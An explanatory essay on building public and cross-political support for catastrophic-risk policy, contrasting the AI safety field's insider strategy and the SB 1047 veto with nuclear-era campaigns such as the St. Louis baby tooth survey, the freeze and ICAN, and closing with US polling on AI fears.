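# Building public and cross-political support for policy on catastrophic risks

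## Why has policy on catastrophic risks been made largely without the public?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as nuclear war or a severe engineered pandemic. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. Much of the recent argument is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

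People who want to change policy on catastrophic risks can use an inside or an outside strategy. An inside strategy involves advising and lobbying officials and companies directly, as when a think tank drafts a clause and explains it to a senator's staff. An outside strategy organises voters, members and protesters to press officials, as when a union asks its members to telephone the senator. Outside strategies depend on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among those that people think about and vote on. An issue can have a voter's support but little salience for her, as when she tells a pollster that the government should prepare for pandemics but then chooses a candidate based on the price of food.

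Campaigners who want a law to survive a change of government often seek a cross-political coalition, in which groups from left and right back the same demand while disagreeing on much else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) reports that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, and Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders from the left, endorsed one declaration of priorities for AI policy, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank. Such coalitions are new in policy on catastrophic risks, where for most of the field's history people talked to officials, donors and one another.

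### Who makes up the field

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI systems. People in the field work in AI companies, non-profit research groups, think tanks, universities and government. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the research gradually moved out of universities because they could not match the money or pace of private developers. American public funders had little interest in funding work on alignment (making AI act according to human values), so most non-profits turned to private donors.

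Those donors very often have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses quantitative reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. The links are also personal. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, hired people from Coefficient Giving and other bodies close to effective altruism, and its founder came from an AI company. METR began as a project of another non-profit, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. Most people in the field live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and many of them live together and have friends in common.

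Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", meaning people with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that each reinforces the others. For example, a student might find the forums, take the career advice, join a company and keep reading the same forums. Drawing on that work, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has outsized influence over policy.

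The group is narrow socially too. MATS, a fellowship that trains many of the field's new researchers, has data on 1,373 applicants for its summer 2026 round, of whom 918, or two in three, were men (*Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*). Men and women met the mentors' standard at similar rates (8.3% and 7.0%), so the imbalance arises mostly before selection, in who hears of the field and wants to join it. The imbalance is shrinking, as women made up 24% of applicants three rounds earlier and 31% in 2026. The range of ideas has also widened. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how scholars blamed the field's ties to effective altruism for a uniform outlook that excluded other voices. It then describes how the field took in work on governance and on the wider systems around a model.

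Few effective altruists place themselves on the right, which makes it harder to build a cross-political coalition. The left does not claim them either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to Elizabeth Warren, while the Washington left thinks they are "the devil".

### The case for staying inside

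The inside strategy did well at gaining access. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists its early landmarks: a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, another at Asilomar in California two years later, a set of principles signed by several thousand researchers, and several new institutes. By 2020 AI researchers had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager had indicated that coming EU rules would build on their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money also funded a talent pipeline into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government.

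People in the field had reasons beyond habit for leaving the public out. Few people decide AI policy, and the field could reach many of them directly. According to Transformer, the attitude was that there was little reason to explain advanced AI to people who were not drafting the proposals. The arguments are also long and technical. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a popular movement, told Transformer that there was "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everybody else, and he doubted that simplified warnings would help the public contribute usefully.

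Another reason was the fear of a partisan fight. Transformer likens the field's methods to "Secret Congress", a nickname for the theory that American legislators compromise most easily on issues voters ignore, because neither party has taken a side yet. On that theory, a campaign that draws public attention to a bipartisan bill may turn it into a party dispute.

The most serious worry was that publicity would start a race to build AI. AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could also make its owner very rich or very strong, so publicizing the danger would also draw attention to the rewards. The standard example is *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* reports that Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Bostrom's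 book brought the idea of existential risk from AI from a few blogs to the New York Times bestseller list. According to Transformer, it also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT and whose founders named safety as a primary concern. Researchers who thought OpenAI too careless then left to found Anthropic, so fear of the technology helped produce two of the leading companies building it.

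The example supports secrecy less than it first appears to. *Superintelligence* did reach a mass audience, but the readers who responded by starting OpenAI were technologists with access to capital, the people an inside strategy sets out to reach. OpenAI's founding is a reason to be careful about telling investors and engineers that a technology is world-changing, but it is little evidence that telling nurses or pastors is dangerous. Nobody can be sure, moreover, that the race would have started much later without the book.

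### What 17 insiders said had gone wrong

Some criticism of this approach has come from AI safety experts themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes their community had made. Nine named too much reliance on abstract theoretical argument, eight said the field was too insular, and six thought it communicated badly with the wider world. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which all arose partly from worries about safety, was probably a bad thing.

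The insularity result, which advocates of public campaigning often cite, supports their case less than they think. Most of the complaints about insularity concerned other specialists. Two interviewees wanted better relations with AI ethicists, who work on problems such as racism in automated systems; two wanted more contact with academia; and two said the field's mathematicians and programmers ignored the social sciences. Another two objected that jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI brings catastrophe, puts newcomers off. Only three of the 17 said outright that the movement had underrated winning over the public and passing laws.

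Jamie Bernardi attributed the neglect to a general mistrust of governments, which had led many in the field to write policy off as a dead end and hope for a technical solution that the first developer would then adopt. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected motivated reasoning, since people had concluded that the world most needed the work they already enjoyed. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that a movement that gathers money, places its people in companies and governments, and keeps secrets looks to outsiders just like a movement that wants power, whatever its motives. He proposed that the field earn legitimacy by being open, explaining the risks in terms the public can check, and putting competence first.

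McLean asks readers not to put much weight on the results. He chose his interviewees partly based on whom he could reach, and all of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, was available. A count of eight means that at least eight people held the view; the other nine may or may not have shared it.

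A commenter on the forum thread *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* argued that the early technical focus may have been right at the time, because the movement's first generation was so bad at politics that its political efforts would have failed or done harm. His example of harm was the Puerto Rico conference, which he blamed for OpenAI, though *Activism by the AI Community* counts the conference as a landmark success. He acknowledged that this defence no longer held once people with political skills began to join.

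### The veto of SB 1047

The inside strategy faced its hardest test in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, applied to the largest and most expensive AI models. It aimed to prevent what it called "critical harms". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples. Developers would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

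California's State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days.

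Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists the bill's supporters and opponents. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk, prominent researchers and the newspaper's editorial board supported it, and more than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed a letter asking Newsom to sign it. The campaign therefore reached beyond political insiders. The groups that fought for the bill even claimed, in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that it had put AI safety at the front of a national movement. But the bill's best-known backers were eminent individuals, and they were all ultimately appealing to Newsom, who had told the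 Los Angeles Times that month that on a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

That remark undercuts much of the case for working through insiders rather than the public. If few people decide, access to them matters a great deal, and an industry with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California can usually buy more of it than a research community can. Newsom's veto showed that expert backing and a lopsided vote in the legislature were not enough to get the bill signed. One veto cannot show that organised voters would have changed the outcome, and his objection to the size threshold was serious, and some supporters of regulation could share it.

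The opposition then grew richer. AI executives and venture capitalists back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. By the spring of 2026, the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. Washington had also become less receptive to concerns about AI safety, which weakened a strategy that depended on quietly advising officials. David Sacks, who had been the Trump White House's chief adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration had responded to AI safety by pushing back.

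### The turn to the public

MIRI turned to the public more than a year before the veto, so the veto did not start the field's move in that direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and changed its purpose around 2003 after concluding that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. For two decades its outreach went mainly to people who might do technical research. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, from January 2024, explains that in 2023 the institute put policy and communications ahead of research.

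MIRI turned to the public partly out of despair. It no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. MIRI was also pleasantly surprised by the response to warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, had the magazine's highest traffic for a week, and non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had predicted. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). One MIRI researcher disagreed with the change and expected more from solid technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers.

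MIRI went public only to a limited extent. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it still named policymakers as its main audience and wanted to reach the public chiefly because elected officials like to please their constituents. It declined to invest in protests or grass-roots organising, which it thought others did better. It also asked people who had long known about the danger but had "largely kept silent" to start by talking to friends and family.

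Others went further over the next two years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit campaigning on AI risk, has paid for 30 media projects, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsors popular YouTube channels. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at a street protest in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

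### Informing, winning support and sharing decisions

"Engaging the public" can mean at least three things, and campaigners shift between them. Informing people succeeds if they understand the risk better, whatever they conclude. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a sponsored video with ControlAI that drew 1.8 million views, yet he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he still leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The video may have informed viewers well, but it had not recruited even its presenter to the cause.

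Winning support means getting people to back a demand and act on it. MIRI says openly that it wants this kind of support. It has already settled on its demand, a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development, and wants the public to make it easier for politicians to agree. Calls to legislators and votes are therefore better measures of success than view counts.

Sharing decisions requires more of campaigners because it lets outsiders change what the campaign demands. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field, criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks for coming from "internal design rather than democratic deliberation", a problem that better videos would not fix. Most of what the field has called its turn to the public belongs under the first two headings. The difference matters most to prospective allies. A union that joins a campaign expecting to help shape its demands has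 good reason to leave if it is handed a finished text to sign.

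## How did scientists and citizens campaign together against nuclear weapons?

Scientists who feared nuclear weapons took their case to the public decades before AI researchers did. They worked with parents, clergy, doctors and trade unionists, and governments changed some of the policies they campaigned against. Historians still disagree about how much of that change the campaigns caused.

The first big alliance grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. American tests in 1954 spread it over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site (Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). Five years later strontium-90, one of the most hazardous substances in fallout, began to show up in American wheat and milk.

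### Milk teeth in St. Louis

In April 1958 a group of scientists and civic leaders in St. Louis, Missouri, set up the Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. According to Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, its founders included the plant physiologist Barry Commoner, a physicist, a paediatrician, the head of the city's federation of churches and Edna Gellhorn, who had long worked for local causes. Many members openly opposed nuclear testing, but the committee never took an official position on it. It gave the public facts about radiation, and that December it began collecting new data on the subject.

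The idea came from Herman Kalckar, a biochemist who had proposed in the journal Nature that scientists measure radiation in the teeth children shed. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so it follows calcium from soil into grass, from grass into cows, and from milk into children's bones and teeth. Unlike bone, which slowly renews itself, the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it took up while forming, so a tooth that falls out at seven reflects the strontium in what a mother and baby ate years before.

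A laboratory could measure the teeth but needed the public to supply them. The committee's volunteers, most of them women, sent forms home through schools and left them in libraries and drugstores. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the time by the Committee for Nuclear Information, credits churches, scout troops, school nurses and especially children's television with recruiting donors. The mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week in the spring of 1960, and 10,000 teeth came in that month. Children got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science" (Mangano, 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*). Both of the city's dental schools backed the project, and the one at Washington University won a federal grant of $197,454 for the analysis. By 1970 the survey had collected almost 300,000 teeth.

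Harold Rosenthal, one of the dental school's researchers, worked out how to interpret the teeth. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal explains that the strontium-90 per gram of calcium in a crown was a fixed multiple of that in the milk on sale when the crown formed. For a front tooth the multiple was 0.63, the sum of two parts. About 32% of the crown forms before birth. The mother's whole diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk does, but only 18% of that level reaches the fetus, so this part contributes 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18, or 0.09. The other 68% forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby lives on milk and takes up strontium at about 80% of the milk's level, so it contributes 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54.

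Levels in front teeth rose from almost nothing before 1950 to a peak of 10.6 picocuries per gram of calcium in late 1963 and early 1964, when levels in milk also peaked. (A picocurie is a unit of radioactivity equal to about two atomic decays a minute.) Second molars, which form almost entirely after birth, reached 14.6. Popular accounts usually give the rise as a multiple, but their figures differ. Becker Medical Library reports a 100-fold rise between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965, while Mangano reports a 50-fold rise between 1950 and 1963. The starting level was so close to zero that the multiple depends mostly on which early year is used as the baseline.

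Rosenthal wrote that the effect of these levels on children's health was "unknown at present", and the survey did not look for illness. Mangano's organisation later tested stored teeth and found that donors who had died of cancer by age 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 as healthy donors, but he calls the work inconclusive.

### Did the teeth bring about the test ban?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Becker Medical Library, the survey's early results, along with a federal study of birth weights and childhood cancer, helped persuade President John F. Kennedy to negotiate the treaty.

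The timing of the teeth makes it less likely that the survey played a large role in the treaty. Children lose their front teeth at about six or seven, so by the summer of 1963 the volunteers had few naturally shed teeth from anyone born after 1957. Rosenthal's average for St. Louis children born in 1957 was 2.79 picocuries, about a quarter of the later peak. The largest increases came from the teeth of children who were babies, or not yet born, when the treaty was signed. The survey's main publication before the treaty, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), covered 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960 and mainly showed that the method worked.

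There is a firmer link slightly later, in the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. According to Mangano, Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented the tooth results there in support of it. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Kennedy thought strong public support was essential to winning the vote, and fallout in children was an argument any parent could follow. Kennedy used it himself, speaking of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones" (CounterPunch, *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022). He also won the grudging support of the military chiefs by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

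The wider protest movement has a better claim than the survey to credit for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Its most important body was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957. One SANE advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". The Republican Alfred Landon and the socialist Norman Thomas both appeared at its 1960 rally in Madison Square Garden. According to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling the major credit for pushing the president towards the treaty. The historian Wittner writes in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, personally played a critical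 part. Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) reports that he carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped write the speech that opened the final talks.

None of this explains why the treaty came in 1963. Kennedy and the British prime minister had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, but Moscow turned it down. In July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev accepted much the same idea. Sceptics argued in The New York Review of Books that public opinion would probably not have produced the treaty without the shock of Cuba and Khrushchev's desperate need to cut the cost of the arms race. That seems right about the timing. Protest better explains why Washington had wanted a ban for years, and perhaps why the treaty covered the tests that put strontium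 in milk. But the problem of inspections could also explain the treaty's scope, since a ban on open-air tests needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and disputes over inspections had repeatedly stalled talks on a complete ban.

The movement's success then nearly ended it. Boyer found that the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Nuclear testing continued underground, where it worried far fewer people.

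### The freeze

The next wave of campaigning began with Randall Forsberg, who had studied the failures of the last one. She was a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm when she learned that talks on a fuller test ban had broken down because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, she wondered why they had not compromised on five.

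By 1979 the main American peace groups were asking their own government to stop building nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a "mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". She said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the demand "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

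Forsberg and a colleague also wrote a plan to win over the peace groups first, then large national organisations, then the general public, and only then enter elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored the plan and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* adds that it carried 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. The campaign then turned down offers to base itself on the East Coast and chose St. Louis for its headquarters, to look as little like a fringe group as possible.

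The nuclear freeze campaign grew very fast. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn it was on the ballot in ten states and some cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in every state but Arizona. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

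The freeze campaign drew much of its strength from other organisations. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, explained what a nuclear war would do to the human body. The American Nurses Association, the National Education Association and 25 national unions endorsed the freeze, as did every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations. Evangelical leaders were divided, with Billy Graham for the freeze and Jerry Falwell against it, but a Gallup poll found that ordinary evangelicals favoured it by more than three to one. America's Catholic bishops spent 1982 drafting a pastoral letter against the arms race, in which they also condemned abortion and challenged peace activists who disagreed with the church on abortion to reconsider.

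Working with such large allies led to quarrels over who was in charge. In California, the businessman Harold Willens paid for much of the ballot campaign, ran it from Los Angeles and expected activists elsewhere to follow his decisions. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and the measure passed by 52% to 48%. One activist complained that the money had not helped build a local network that could produce 100 letters at short notice.

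### How the White House answered

Maar's account is valuable because he read the administration's files. In April 1982 an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze would probably crowd out every public issue except jobs. He advised colleagues not to mock its supporters, whose beliefs might be "strongly rooted in the morals of the argument". Another aide argued that the White House would have to use the freeze movement's language to win over any of its followers. Officials would agree that nuclear war was horrific, then present Reagan's arms build-up as the way to prevent it.

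At a press conference that November, Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that Moscow directed it, and a declassified FBI report later supported his statement.

Officials also looked for ways to split the coalition. An unsigned memo of December 1982 proposed using the abortion issue to divide Catholic bishops from their parishioners, and warned of heavy losses among Catholic voters otherwise. In March 1983, in his "evil empire" speech, Reagan told the evangelicals' national convention that he would agree to a freeze if only he could freeze "the Soviets' global desires". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous summer, partly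 as an effective reply to the freeze.

The Reagan administration's most elaborate operation was its response to *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear war from Lawrence, Kansas. Nearly 100 million people watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His staff listed 26 possible responses, none of which disputed the film's picture of nuclear war. They wanted viewers to ask how to prevent such a war and to see his policy as the answer. The secretary of state, George Shultz, gave that answer in an interview straight after the film, and a friendly lobby group held 110 press conferences the next morning.

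The House of Representatives also backed the freeze, passing a resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149 after more than 40 hours of debate spread over seven weeks. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. They could do so because the resolution was non-binding and, as the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) shows, had many exceptions. For instance, until both countries had ratified an agreement, nothing in it would stop the United States from modernising and deploying nuclear weapons, which is most of what a freeze was meant to stop. Reagan, with some justification, called it "internally inconsistent" in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983).

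The week after that vote, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. It had held up the missile's funding five months earlier. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) hailed that delay in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* as the first successful revolt against a major weapons programme in American history. In October the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*, 1983). The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states in that year's presidential election.

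### What historians credit the freeze with

Wittner makes the largest claim for the disarmament movement's influence. In *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's report of his talk, he says public opinion, driven by the movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons over sixty years. For the 1980s he points to the order of events. In March 1982 a Democratic and a Republican senator announced a nuclear freeze resolution. In April Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". By the autumn of 1983 he was talking to Shultz about proposing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Within a decade both superpowers had stopped testing and cut their arsenals.

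The evidence that the freeze movement changed Reagan's language is strong, since White House memos from the same weeks recommend such a change and give the freeze as the reason. The evidence that it changed his policy is weaker, because the administration had announced its arms talks in the autumn of 1981, when the freeze was still small. In a passage quoted by History News Network, Reagan recalled that the talks started early partly because of concern in West Germany and other European countries, so European protesters may deserve more of the credit than American ones. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator who commented on Wittner's talk, agreed that officials responded to the movement every day, but said the administration also tried to win over the public. Reagan's early offer to scrap all medium-range missiles, for example, was a ploy to win public support for deploying them, because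 officials expected Moscow to refuse.

The treaties came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the freeze campaign was already in decline. Wittner argues that Gorbachev had absorbed the Western peace movement's ideas, often met its leaders and acted on their advice, and quotes him saying so. If Wittner is right, the movement affected American policy mainly through its influence on Gorbachev, which its campaigners could not have planned. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, trace the change to Reagan's long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar thinks they neglect domestic politics, but the two explanations are compatible, because a president who already disliked the weapons would find it easier to give way to people who wanted to get rid of them.

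Reagan also helped the freeze movement grow by talking loosely of winnable nuclear war. Forsberg disputed that he had started it, and said in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987) that it would have existed even if Jimmy Carter had been re-elected. The Massachusetts vote, held before Reagan took office, supports her claim about the movement's origin, but it seems less likely that a million people would have turned out in New York without him.

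The freeze never happened. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th anniversary June 12 peace rally* argues that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that people then lost sight of the narrower goal of a freeze. Campaigners were still calling for a freeze four decades later, in the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025).

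### A ban without the nuclear powers

The third campaign, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), bypassed the nuclear powers and worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons. Its demand, to make the weapons illegal for everyone, was as simple as Forsberg's. Laforge's *Nuclear abolition is focus of UN meetings in New York* describes how ICAN helped steer a treaty through the United Nations. The UN adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

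ICAN and its allies focused on what nuclear weapons do to people, rather than on deterrence and numbers of missiles, the traditional subjects of arms control. The treaty obliges its members to help people harmed by nuclear use or testing and to clean up contaminated land, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*. At a meeting of the members in 2025, ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, spoke of the 38,000 children who died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kazakhstan, which chaired the meeting, said it was motivated by the more than 450 nuclear tests conducted on its soil, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025).

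The treaty came into force in January 2021 and has 75 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) notes that more than 12,000 warheads remain and the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

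ICAN's effect is easier to judge than the effects of the campaigns in the earlier cases. ICAN can fairly claim some credit for the treaty's existence, but it cannot claim a reduction in any arsenal. Parke told reporters that the conference had still influenced nuclear powers, citing Britain's newly opened inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expansion of its compensation law for test victims. Her evidence is that both governments knew the subject would come up and acted within days of the meeting. The timing might be a coincidence. If it isn't, the humanitarian argument has led governments to help people harmed by nuclear tests, which is what it was best suited to do.

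### What carries over to AI and pandemics

Each campaign depended on organisations that already existed. The tooth survey could not have reached nearly every family in St. Louis without the schools, and the freeze campaign worked through town meetings, denominations and unions that had met for other purposes for generations. ICAN worked through the UN and willing foreign ministries. Most AI campaigns have tried to build their own membership from nothing, which is harder than what any of these campaigns did.

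A simple demand helped the campaigns for the freeze and the ban treaty. Forsberg's insistence that the freeze be mutual seems especially useful to campaigners on AI, whose opponents reply that China would race ahead. The St. Louis committee was an exception. It made no demands, which is probably why a mayor, two dental schools and a federal grant-maker could all take part, while SANE, a separate body, made them. The freeze's simplicity made it easy to support, but it was also easy to weaken in a resolution, and members of Congress could vote for it one week and for the MX missile the next.

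The harms in these campaigns were physical or local, or campaigners presented them that way. Strontium was in the milk families drank, *The Day After* showed the destruction of a real town in Kansas, and Kazakhstan's delegates could speak of test sites in their own country. Public concern fell once the 1963 treaty had removed the danger people could find in their food, even though the bombs remained. Campaigners who build support for action on superintelligence by talking about harms that people already see or expect soon will probably lose some of that support if a law fixes only those harms.

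The first difference between the nuclear campaign and one on AI is that the public had already seen evidence of the danger. In 1958 most American adults could remember the Second World War, and photographs and newsreels had shown them what bombing did to cities and what a single bomb did to Hiroshima. Campaigners did not have to persuade them that the weapon worked. Nobody has seen a superintelligence kill anyone, so campaigners on AI must first convince people that this is possible. Pandemics are closer to the nuclear case in this respect, since nearly everyone remembers COVID-19. But campaigners on pandemics have no obvious thing to freeze, because some of the research that could produce a dangerous virus also helps to make vaccines.

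AI risk also lacks physical evidence like the strontium-90 in children's milk teeth. Scientists argued about what strontium-90 did to children, but any suitable laboratory could detect it. Estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe are judgements, and experts' judgements differ enormously. AI is also a product that voters use and companies sell, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to governments and had no use in households.

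Verification may be the most awkward difference between the 1963 test ban and a pause on AI. The 1963 ban was possible partly because other countries could detect an open-air explosion from a distance. Companies train AI systems indoors, on computers that also do ordinary work, so a pause on AI would be more like a ban on underground tests. Negotiators dropped underground tests from the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on inspections. They did not complete a treaty covering those tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

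## What does the public think about catastrophic risks, and how much does it care?

In a September 2026 poll, nearly three in four Americans said they were worried about AI threatening human survival. In another pollster's survey that October, only 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. These results can both be right, because the first poll counted people who were worried and the second asked people to rank their worries. Polls can also measure how strongly people feel, but headlines usually leave that out.

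### How many people worry

The survival figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found 38% of adults very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives the wording: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The sample was 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. (Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet, but its other figures match the pollster's own.)

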